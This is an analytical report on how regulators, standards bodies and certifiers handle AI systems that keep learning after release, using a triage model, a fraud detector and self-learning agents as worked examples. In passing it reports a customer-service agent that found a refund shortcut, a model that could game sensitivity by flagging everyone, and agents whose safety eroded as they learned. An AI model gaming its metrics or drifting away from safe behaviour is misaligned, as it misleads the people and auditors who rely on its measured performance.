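A provider that chooses its own metrics can improve the score without improving the system. This could easily happen by accident at the forecasting company, which plans to retrain the model on recent data and update how it normalises the inputs. If it also updates the data used for comparison, retraining will almost automatically lower the index, even if the forecasts are no better, because the training data will look more like the live data. Comparing the live data with a fixed reference as well would guard against this.

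A triage model could also score 100% on sensitivity by calling every patient urgent. A retraining pipeline that always selected the most sensitive version could move in that direction without anyone intending it. The supplier would therefore need a second metric that limits how many non-urgent patients the model marks as urgent. Learning systems can find such shortcuts on their own, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did with refunds.

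### Cost and evidence

The specification doesn't estimate costs, but its prerequisites are substantial: monitoring infrastructure, people who can turn legal requirements into metrics, and an AI literacy programme for the staff involved. Large providers can spread the cost by reusing much of this work for similar systems, which a small supplier with one product can't do.

For the triage model, doctors' time would probably cost more than software. Suppose the model classes 1,600 patients a week as non-urgent and 20 of them are actually urgent. To find all 20, somebody has to follow up all 1,600. Following up a random quarter would take less work but find only about five of the 20, and the supplier would have to estimate the total from those. At a true sensitivity of 95%, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.3% of weeks to about 7%, or three or four false alarms a year.

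Neither TS 104 008 nor ETSI's launch statement reports a trial on a real system. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* calls the specification the first to allow continuous, automatic tracking of regulatory requirements for AI, but the institute played a key role in the consortium that worked on it. A useful trial would put known faults into some retrained versions of a system and record how many faults the checks caught, how long the checks took, how many false alarms they raised and how many staff hours they used.

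### Testing, documentation, data and security

ETSI has published four other documents that a provider could use alongside continuous auditing. Three are technical reports, so they only inform.

| Document | Subject | What it asks after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| TS 104 008 | Continuous auditing | A new assessment each time a new model goes live |
| TR 103 910 | Testing | Suggested tests of the new data and model, then monitoring for drift |
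| TR 104 119 | Documentation | Guidance on keeping records current |
| TR 104 180 | Data quality | Metrics that a provider can apply to the new training data |
| EN 304 223 | Security | New security testing after a major update |

TR 103 910, published in February 2025, describes tests for each phase of a model's life, from planning to operation. It separates choosing the best of several candidate models from testing whether the chosen one meets its acceptance criteria. It recommends monitoring the incoming data, predictions and business results once the model is in use, and retraining or recalibrating the model when performance declines.

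Its test methods include differential testing, which compares two programs that ought to give the same results. The triage supplier could adapt this by running last week's and this week's versions on the same patients and asking doctors to review the cases where the results differ. That would take much less of the doctors' time than reviewing every case, but it would miss any mistake that both versions made.

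The report also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It lists possible causes of faults, including deviations in the reward, a poor balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, and erroneous feedback loops. These are closer to the problems of a self-learning agent than most tests for fixed models are. A provider would still have to turn them into tests with thresholds.

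ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (TR 104 119, 2025) provides the documentation scheme for continuous audits. TS 104 008 says that its documentation "shall" follow this scheme, but lists the report only among references that are not needed for conformance, so it is unclear whether the scheme is mandatory. Under the scheme, the supplier would keep all the records; a conformity assessment body would receive test protocols, results and audit logs; the hospital, as operator, would receive dashboards and alerts; and patients would have public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety. A hospital that wanted to know why the supplier chose 92% would have to request records beyond its dashboards and alerts.

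ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* page describes the group responsible for the testing, documentation and auditing documents. It announces plans for documentation templates and for using AI to write test specifications, create test data and record results. These changes could make weekly audits cheaper. Using AI would also make the rule on uncertainty in AI-based tools more important, because a faulty test generator could repeat the same mistake every week.

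TR 104 180, published in May 2026, defines 18 data quality metrics, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness, anonymity and label quality. Unlike the continuous-auditing specification, it includes trials on public datasets. ETSI applied ten metrics to 20,631 records from 100 simulated aircraft engines and eight to 32,561 records from the 1994 US census.

The engine data scored 100% for completeness, accuracy and integrity, but the accuracy test was weak. ETSI took 192 readings from one sensor and counted a reading as accurate if it lay within three standard deviations of the average of those same readings. A sensor that consistently read one degree too high would have passed. For timeliness, 99.4% of the data arrived within a tenth of a second, but ETSI simulated the delays because the dataset is a static file.

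The census data did worse. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some people, and none of the sensitive fields were masked or encrypted. About 10.9% of the women had high incomes, compared with 30.6% of the men. The ratio is 0.36, well below the 0.8 that ETSI gives as a common warning level for bias. ETSI calls this "representation bias", but the metric compares outcomes, not how well the data represents each group. Women made up only a third of the records, but the ratio would be the same if they had made up half.

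ETSI's trial of label quality checked only 153 people, fewer than 0.5% of the records. All had capital gains above $50,000 and were among the easiest to label, and the dataset correctly labelled every one as a high earner. ETSI acknowledges that the accuracy of demographic data is often impossible to measure without an outside source of truth, such as tax records.

The same problem affects the triage model's retraining data. If 30 missed patients remain wrongly recorded as non-urgent among 5,000 arrivals, 99.4% of the labels are correct, but if 1,000 of those arrivals were urgent, 3% of the urgent patients are mislabelled. The supplier should therefore measure label quality separately for urgent patients before each retraining. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the group behind the metrics has also built an open-source tool that scores a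 dataset on all 18. The tool makes weekly measurement more practical, although it can't supply the missing diagnoses. ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a technical specification and developing standard test procedures for them.

Security requires its own checks because retraining lets attackers influence a model through its data. *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026) describes the work of ETSI's committee on securing AI, which includes baseline cybersecurity requirements. EN 304 223 sets out such requirements for the whole life cycle, and calls on developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing. A supplier could argue that an ordinary weekly retraining isn't a major update. Testing any version whose training data came from a new source would be safer, even if the model appears to have changed little.

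## Certifying ethics, transparency and safe failure: the IEEE criteria

IEEE SA starts from aims such as treating people with dignity, which ETSI's procedure can easily miss because it leaves out any duty that nobody can turn into a metric. IEEE SA's 7000 series of standards turns the values of the people a system affects into design requirements, and its CertifAIEd programme certifies individual AI products against ethical criteria. Both concentrate on decisions made while designing a system, so they apply less well once the system changes in use.

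### From values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out five processes for building ethical values into a system. In the first, the development team describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. For the bank's fraud detector, the people affected include customers whose payments it blocks, shopkeepers who lose sales, and the bank's own staff.

In the second process, the team asks these groups which values the system could help or harm. To avoid missing any, it applies several ethical theories, considering the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties people owe each other. The organisation then ranks the values, and the team records them in a value register.

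The third process turns values into requirements. Suppose customers say that having a card refused at a supermarket till is humiliating, so the value at stake is dignity. The team might write an ethical value requirement that no customer should stay locked out of their money by mistake, and then a system requirement that a person review every blocked payment within 15 minutes. In the fourth process, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and designs controls, such as an alert when the queue of blocked payments grows too long. The fifth, transparency management, runs alongside the others and keeps stakeholders informed about these decisions.

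An auditor can trace the 15-minute rule back to the value it protects, or start from dignity and check that some requirement covers it. But conformity only shows that the team followed the process. Customers might still disagree with how the bank ranked their values.

IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* describes IEEE 7000 as covering "concept exploration and development", the stages before a system goes into use. Suppose the bank has enough staff to review 200 blocked payments a day, and retraining the system raises the number blocked from 150 to 600. The bank can no longer keep to 15 minutes, even though no requirement has changed. Engineers could use the value register to understand why this matters, but they would still need a monitor on review times to detect it.

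### Transparency, bias and safe failure

IEEE 7001 provides what IEEE SA's *IEEE 7001-2021* (2022) calls "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It has separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes, because these groups need different information. A system could therefore score well for investigators and badly for the public. For users, the scale runs roughly as follows:

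| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user |

Designers can use the levels to specify a new system, and assessors can use them to examine an existing one. Retraining can make the handbook and training material at levels 1 and 2 out of date without anyone noticing. An explanation at level 3 comes from the version in use, so retraining should affect it less. A level 4 explanation could become wrong after the bank retrains the system, so it ought to name the version it describes.

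IEEE 7003, approved in 2024, deals with algorithmic bias. An organisation following it identifies the people a system affects, checks how well its data represents them, assesses the risks, evaluates the results, and records this work in a bias profile. The evaluation continues while the system is in use because drift can introduce bias after release. For example, the fraud detector might wrongly block 1% of payments both before and after a retraining. If customers who recently moved to the country make a tenth of the payments, the rate for those customers could rise from 1% to 3% while everyone else's fell to about 0.8%, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The bank would have to decide how large a difference it could accept.

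The fourth standard, IEEE 7009, covers fail-safe design, in which a failing system moves into a condition that limits the harm. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources of failure: stresses from the operating environment, worn components, and inadequate models of the environment. Drift fits the last well. When the fraud detector fails, the bank could switch to an older version or a simple set of rules. If the bank had retrained the older version on the same corrupted records, both would fail together, so the fallback should not learn alongside the main system. The bank would also have to test the fallback periodically on current data, because a frozen model can drift too.

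While the standard was in draft, StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7009* listed procedures for rating a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong". The scope in IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) no longer mentions a scale, so buyers shouldn't assume conformity comes with a grade.

IEEE 7009 took seven years from authorisation to publication. Its working group left an unusually good record of its reading. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the group, introduces a public list of 505 sources for the standard and a planned extension. The list includes 365 systematic syntheses of research and 70 empirical studies. Wallace warns that being listed doesn't mean a source influenced the text.

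### How CertifAIEd works

IEEE SA began developing CertifAIEd in 2018. The programme has four suites of criteria, covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd* (2022), the specification for accountability, derives its criteria by analysing "drivers and inhibitors", the factors that help or hinder an organisation in being accountable. For example, clear human authority over a system would be a driver, and indifference to complaints would be an inhibitor.

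Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) reports that the certification criteria come from IEEE 7000. The connection is probably looser, since the certification programme started three years before IEEE 7000 was published. A developer doesn't appear to need IEEE 7000 to get a certificate, although IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Process* recommends the 7000 series as preparation.

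Certification has four phases. The developer and an authorised assessor first agree on the scope. They then draw up an ethical profile of the product, considering how it could support or undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust, where people will use it. They also estimate how likely and severe these effects would be. The profile determines which suites apply and how many criteria the developer has to meet, with fewer for a low-risk product.

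In the third phase, the developer collects evidence for each criterion and compiles it into a document called a Case for Ethics. An authorised certifier reviews this document in the fourth phase and reports how far the product fulfils each criterion. IEEE SA's guide mentions no overall score or pass mark.

An IEEE assessor works more closely with the developer than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. IEEE SA expects assessors to help developers understand the criteria and strengthen their documentation, whereas certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006 may not recommend particular solutions to a client. The certifier's separate review in the IEEE scheme is therefore important, because an assessor who has helped to improve a case may find it hard to judge it impartially.

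IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes a cheaper option for products that aren't ready for certification. A trained individual can carry out a basic review and let the company use the label "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The individual pays $999 a year for a licence, and the company pays $499 a year for a place on a register. Upgrading to full certification costs $2,999, minus the listing fee. IEEE SA states that these reviews don't meet its certification requirements, but the two labels are similar enough that a hurried buyer could confuse them.

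For a self-learning product, a certificate's period of validity matters more than its price. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* doesn't specify how long the mark remains valid or which changes would require a new assessment. The two-year limit in the *Certificate of Recognition* applies to an assessor's authorisation, not to a product. A buyer should therefore ask which version the certifier examined, when the certificate expires, and whether the developer has to report retraining.

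### Vienna's email sorter

The first product to go through the process was an email classifier at Wiener Stadtwerke, the City of Vienna's utility group. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (November 2021) announced that Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

Wiener Stadtwerke's classifier assigns customers' emails to one of about 15 categories so that the right team can answer them. According to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, more than 1,000 emails arrive each day, and sorting them by hand, at just under 30 seconds each, took one person's whole working day. Wiener Stadtwerke trained the classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. Since an employee still reads every email and decides what to do, a wrong category mostly causes delay.

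Five IEEE experts rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of the 26 values. They classed it as low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant suite. Because of the low rating, the company had to address only 43 of that suite's criteria. These included error analysis, the reduction of false positives, human authority and the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference".

Wiener Stadtwerke described the system and supplied the evidence, while IEEE rated the risk, chose the criteria and evaluated the case (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022, in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*). The evidence filled 150 pages, or about three and a half pages per criterion, and included screenshots, minutes of meetings, organisation charts and data analyses.

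The experts concluded that the case justified certification. They also gave feedback and suggested improvements on each criterion, but the published account doesn't identify the criteria on which the classifier did worst. Dietmar Schabus, who wrote it, was a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, so his view that the framework is practical and strict enough is that of a satisfied client. The account also doesn't discuss retraining. If the company introduced a new tariff and customers began writing about it, the old categories might no longer fit, and the account doesn't explain whether the mark would remain valid after an update.

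Uptake since then is hard to measure. IEEE SA refers to a public registry of certified products, but its product page gives no total. TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, issued its first CertifAIEd certificate in 2024, nearly three years after Vienna's. The certificate went to Digicust, an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance, and the process took about a year. That is too long to repeat each time for a system that is retrained weekly.

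### Would two assessors agree?

Critics of ethical certification can argue that "dignity" means different things to different people, so a product's result depends on who assesses it. This objection is weak against some of the Vienna criteria. Two assessors should usually agree on whether a company has analysed its classifier's errors, though they are more likely to disagree on whether it has done enough to avoid indifference.

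The published Vienna account doesn't help settle the matter, because it gives the panel's conclusions without the five experts' separate ratings. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark offers some indirect evidence. Its human reviewers agreed much less on whether an answer treated harmful behaviour as acceptable than on whether the answer was unsafe. They read short answers rather than 150-page cases, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that agreement falls as questions require more interpretation.

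A direct test would have several assessors judge the same Case for Ethics independently, and would correct for chance agreement. Suppose two assessors each pass 90% of the criteria. If they chose which ones to pass at random, they would still agree on 82% of the criteria on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 35 of Vienna's 43. If they actually agreed on 85%, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

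Disagreement during profiling could matter even more. If one panel calls a product low-risk and another doesn't, they will set different numbers of criteria, and the developer may meet one set but not the other.

IEEE SA responds that its four phases provide "a consistent pathway" for certification. Assessors receive training, developers use a common template, and a certifier reviews the result independently. IEEE SA also defends adapting the criteria to each product, arguing that a single checklist would burden low-risk systems unnecessarily. The training, template and review should reduce careless differences between assessors, but assessors who follow the same procedure can still reach different judgements.

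P8000.1, a project that IEEE SA authorised in June 2026, may produce a stronger answer. IEEE SA describes it as a methodology for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, with scoring that accounts for how principles such as privacy, fairness and transparency affect one another. Fixed scores would make assessors much easier to compare, although assessors could still agree on a score for the wrong reasons.

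### Projects on agents and learning systems

Several of the many other AI projects IEEE SA has under way bear on self-learning systems, and P3395 has the broadest subject. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, P3395 addresses malicious use, competitive races between developers, organisational risks and "rogue" AI. The standard will define terms and a strategy for reducing the risks from AI models' behaviour, but will describe applications only generally. IEEE SA authorised the project in September 2023 and still lists it as active. *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) identifies areas that AI standards should cover, to inform the drafting of P3395.

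IEEE SA's P3777, *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, is closer to a test. Authorised in December 2025, it would set common metrics and reporting rules for agents and may cover dimensions such as robustness, ethical compliance and adaptability. It would use yes-or-no measures wherever possible, such as whether an agent deleted a customer's files, which avoids much of the difficulty of relying on assessors' judgement. A high adaptability score would need careful interpretation, because learning made the agents in SEABench less safe.

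IEEE SA's P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, extends the fail-safe standard to cover how to respond when an autonomous system behaves abnormally. Authorised in November 2024, it would define capabilities that give operators a basis for intervening. Applying it to a self-learning agent depends heavily on how normal behaviour is defined, and the agent's recent behaviour alone would be a poor reference.

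IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) lists 88 proposals before the committee that reviews new IEEE projects. It does not record whether they were approved. The proposals cover topics such as the governance of autonomous agents (P1968), the operational life cycle of generative AI (P4211), the observability of AI systems (P4213) and software engineering with agents (P4161). No title mentions continual learning or self-evolving agents, though a standard on life cycles or observability could well cover them.

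The most relevant IEEE SA project for medical AI is P63685, *Standard for Post-Market Surveillance of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, authorised in September 2025. It would add requirements, metrics and methods for machine learning to the existing framework for monitoring devices after sale.

### The triage model under the IEEE criteria

The triage supplier would begin by asking patients, nurses and ambulance crews what they value. Suppose patients who speak little of the local language worry that staff will overlook them. Under IEEE 7000, the supplier could turn that worry into a requirement that the model catch at least 92% of urgent cases in this group as well as overall. Under IEEE 7003, the supplier would keep checking the figure as the model changed. With only 20 such urgent patients a week, one missed case would move the figure by five percentage points, so the supplier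 would have to pool results over several months. At level 3 of IEEE 7001, a nurse could ask why the model had just classed a patient as non-urgent. Under IEEE 7009, the supplier would design a safe fallback, such as having nurses assess every patient whenever the model failed a check or stopped producing results. CertifAIEd assessors would probably rate the model as a higher risk than Vienna's email sorter and apply several suites of criteria. The certifier would then review the supplier's evidence for one version and its plans for retraining, and the hospital's contract would need to state when a new version had to be reassessed.

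## Freezing the model or approving its changes in advance: rules in medicine, aviation and road vehicles

Industries with older safety rules have found two main ways to decide when a changed product has to be reassessed. Aviation engineers are drafting a standard that would keep models from learning in service, so that an aircraft flies with the version that passed its tests. The US Food and Drug Administration instead lets makers of medical devices describe planned changes before a product goes on sale and make them later without applying again.

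### How a predetermined change control plan works

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily have such an effect, but reviews take too long to repeat for a model that is retrained every week. The FDA received an application for version 5 of MammoScreen, software for reading mammograms, on 5 March 2026 and cleared it 16 weeks later, on 26 June (FDA, 2026).

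Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission. Plans are optional, and the law allows them for any kind of device. FDA issued nonbinding guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

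A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an impact assessment. The description lists each planned change, and FDA recommends keeping the list short and the changes specific enough to test, such as retraining to improve accuracy or adding support for another make of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same update.

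The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. The manufacturer should also explain how it will compare a new version with earlier ones, including the original, to guard against small losses that add up over many versions. Rolling back a bad update comes up only in an appendix, in a question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for it.

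The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a webinar for manufacturers (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), says the assessment should also discuss how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan needs a new submission to FDA. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the company needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answers) from the one in its protocol. In another example, a patient monitor retrained to improve its sensitivity turns out to predict a crisis before it starts. The manufacturer needs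 a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Selling a device that deviates from its plan can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction.

The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, even continuously while the device is in use. It suggests that manufacturers define limits for such updates and discuss them with the agency before applying for authorization.

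### A plan for brain scans

In June, the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity together with a plan for future changes to the software. On CT scans of the head, the software outlines unusually bright areas, which can indicate bleeding, and calculates their volume. A doctor reviews its output alongside the original images.

The plan allows two changes. Brainomix may retrain the model on larger datasets with more examples of particular types of haemorrhage, and it may adjust the probability thresholds for particular types. It must test each new version under the same framework as the original, against criteria fixed in advance, and lock the model before release so that it does not change in use. The plan does not cover "adaptive algorithms that will continuously learn in the field".

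The public summary leaves out the pass marks for updates. It gives goals for the original version, including an upper confidence limit below 7.5 ml on the average volume error, but for later versions it only rules out "unacceptable degradation", without defining it. If the limit for updates were also 7.5 ml, a new version could be noticeably worse than the last and still pass. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the performance requirements for updates, so a hospital could reasonably ask Brainomix for the figures.

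These documents provide little evidence on how well change plans work. The guidance relies on hypothetical examples, and the test results in the Brainomix summary cover only the original version. A manufacturer with a plan may still make a new submission later. FDA had cleared MammoScreen 4 with a plan, but version 5 went through a new submission, and the public record doesn't explain why.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

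The EU AI Act has a similar but much less detailed arrangement for high-risk systems. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after market release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if only existing customers keep using the system.

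Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. A statement that the triage model "will retrain weekly" would probably not be enough, because it does not specify how the model's performance will change.

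The exception may not cover retraining that engineers run by hand. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an automatic pipeline better than manual retraining. A provider that retrains manually could still rely on Article 3(23), because a change it planned in the initial assessment is not a "substantial modification".

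| | United States (medical devices) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Change that needs a new review | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | An unplanned one that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Where planned changes go | A change plan, authorised with the device | The technical documentation for the initial assessment |
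| Required content | Changes, protocol and impact assessment | Changes, performance and measures to stay compliant |
| Who reviews it | The FDA | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |

The US rule depends on what a change could do, while the European definition depends on whether the change actually affects compliance. Suppose the triage supplier made an unplanned change that raised sensitivity from 95% to 97%. The US could require a submission, because the change might significantly affect the device's effectiveness. The EU might not require a new assessment if the system still met every requirement. But the supplier would have to test the new version thoroughly to confirm that it did, so the European rule would reduce the supplier's paperwork more than its testing.

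The last row of the table probably matters most. For emergency triage, the Act lets the provider do its own conformity assessment, unless the product is also a medical device that needs a notified body. A provider could therefore write its own change plan, judge it adequate and later decide that a new version complied with it. In the US, the FDA reviews the plan at the start, although it doesn't check each update either.

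### Functional safety and frozen models

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the sensor and valve that cut off a boiler's gas when the flame goes out. Engineers identify the hazards, rate how serious each failure would be and follow stricter development rules for the more serious ones. The resulting evidence describes one fixed design, and a controller that keeps learning soon stops matching that design.

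Aviation has the clearest restriction. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", meaning models that train on examples with known answers and then stay fixed. The stated reason is that allowing only offline learning "limits risk by preventing online learning". The standard also excludes functions above assurance level C, on a scale where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

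The restriction follows from how aviation engineers approve ordinary software, which involves tracing source code back to the requirement it fulfils. They can't do this directly for a machine-learning model, because its detailed design comes from training on data. The draft therefore relies more on controlling the data, the training process and the measured performance. If a model kept learning in flight, none of that evidence would cover its latest version.

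A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model by retraining it on the ground, putting the new version through the assurance process and installing it as new software, but this takes time. Suppose a landing system learned to recognise runways from images of halogen lights, and airports then switched to LEDs. The frozen system could perform worse at those airports until the next release.

The aviation standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee intends a second issue to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and a preparatory report on that subject is due in June 2027. Covering reinforcement learning may not lead to learning in service, since a developer can train a model by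 reinforcement and then freeze it.

Rules for road vehicles are less strict. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses "the risk of undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level" and does not exclude learning on the road. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for so many uses of AI, so the document mainly helps developers build an assurance argument, a reasoned case that a particular system is safe enough. Developers have to re-evaluate this argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. A clause titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment" suggests that the document was written mainly for new releases, not for cars that change their own models while driving.

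UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also relies on a structured safety argument and doesn't prescribe a technology. A developer could in principle argue that its cars learn safely on the road, but it would need evidence about versions of the system that don't exist yet, which is much harder to produce than test results for a finished version.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's technical report on functional safety, applies to all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against failures of AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies into classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for those in Class I, but a controller that learned in service would be hard to place there. As a technical report, TR 5469 can't forbid anything, but its successor, TS 22440,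 will contain requirements.

| Document | Applies to | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Excluded from the first issue |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Not excluded by the scope; includes a clause on retraining and re-approval |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Not excluded, but the developer must justify it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Not excluded; guidance only |
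| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | All industries | Undecided; committee draft in June 2026 |

Freezing makes more sense for an aircraft than for the triage model. A bad update to an aircraft could kill hundreds of people, and runways change slowly. A flu season can push a frozen triage model below its 92% minimum within weeks, so a change plan would probably suit the hospital better.

### A change plan for the triage model

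A short plan for the triage model might look like this. The figures other than the 92% minimum are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights once a week; the inputs, the two output categories and the intended patients (adults) stay the same |
| Permitted data | The hospital's records from the past 24 months, with outcomes confirmed by doctors, including a followed-up sample of patients the model classed as non-urgent |
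| Retraining method | Start each time from the originally assessed weights; use fixed code and settings; produce one candidate a week |
| Test set | 1,000 urgent and 2,000 non-urgent patients from other hospitals, hidden from the developers; replace a quarter of the cases every three months |
| Pass mark | Catch at least 935 of the urgent patients and mark no more than 500 of the others as urgent |
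| Release | An engineer approves the results, and the hospital receives release notes |
| Rollback | If sensitivity falls below 92% on the latest 400 confirmed urgent patients, return to an earlier version that reaches 92% on those patients; if there is none, nurses assess everyone |

The pass mark is higher than 92% because a version can score well by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of 91% would pass about 15% of the time if the mark were 920, but only about 0.3% of the time at 935. A version at 95% would still pass about 99% of the time at the higher mark, but one at 93%, which meets the hospital's minimum, would fail about 70% of the time. The supplier would then keep the previous version in use, which is safe only if that version still works on current patients.

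Several entries address problems that other instruments leave to the supplier. Starting each version from the original weights stops small losses from accumulating. Producing only one candidate a week prevents the supplier from training ten and choosing the one that scored best by chance. The limit on flagging non-urgent patients stops the model from reaching high sensitivity by marking everyone as urgent.

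The rollback rule needs its final step because an older version isn't always better. If a bad update caused the fall in sensitivity, the previous version will probably fix it. If a new virus caused it, the previous version may do just as badly or worse, and the hospital will need the nurses. The rule is also slow when doctors take weeks to confirm outcomes, so the hospital would want a drift measure or continuous auditing as an earlier warning.

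The following table shows which later changes would need a new assessment if the FDA had authorised this plan and the supplier had also included it in its technical documentation under the AI Act. The answers are based on the wording of the two sets of rules, and a regulator could disagree with the less certain ones.

| Later change | New US submission? | New EU assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining that catches 948 of the 1,000 urgent patients | No | No |
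| Software replaces doctors in confirming outcomes | Likely | If compliance is affected |
| Heart-rate readings from ambulances become a new input | Likely | If compliance is affected |
| The supplier lowers the pass mark to 900 | Likely | Probably |
| The hospital starts using the model for children | Likely | Yes |
| A flu season lowers sensitivity without any retraining | No | No |

Replacing the doctors is like the ventilator example, because the supplier would be changing how it establishes the right answers. That could corrupt both the training data and the live checks. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan itself, and FDA expects that changes to the plan will generally need a new submission.

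Both sets of rules can require a new assessment only when somebody changes the system, and the flu season changes only the patients. The supplier would still have to act, under the plan's rollback rule and its general duties to keep the product safe, but it wouldn't need a new assessment. A weekly retraining that caught only 928 urgent patients wouldn't need one either, because the supplier couldn't release that version under the plan.

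### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

The triage plan works because the model does one job, which the supplier can test with one set of patients. A general-purpose agent might book travel, write software, and keep notes and tools from both. Its developer can't list the tasks in advance, and so can't write a test for each one or describe precisely how the agent will change.

Restricting the agent to harmless experience would not solve this. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests after it saved strategies from ordinary software problems. A permitted-data rule that excluded malware, fraud and other obviously dangerous subjects would have allowed that experience.

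The developer could instead set a minimum safety level and test for it after every change, but the number of tests grows quickly. If the agent saves 50 notes a day, and the developer runs the 3,000 tests needed to support a failure rate below 0.1% after each one, that is 150,000 tests a day. The changes can also affect one another. With 20 saved tools, each either present or absent, there are more than a million possible combinations, so nobody could do a full impact assessment of their interactions.

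Saving changes in batches would make testing much more practical. The agent in use would stay frozen during the day while its proposed notes and tools collected in a separate store. Overnight, the developer would add them to a copy, run the 3,000 tests and release the copy only if it passed. Brainomix's plan is similar, although its releases need not be daily. The agent could not immediately use what it learned, so a mistake it made in the morning could recur until the next day.

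Even then, the tests would cover only a sample of what people might ask the agent to do. Rolling back is also less effective than it is for a triage model with nurses standing by, because restoring yesterday's notes does not recall an email or recover a payment the agent sent this morning.

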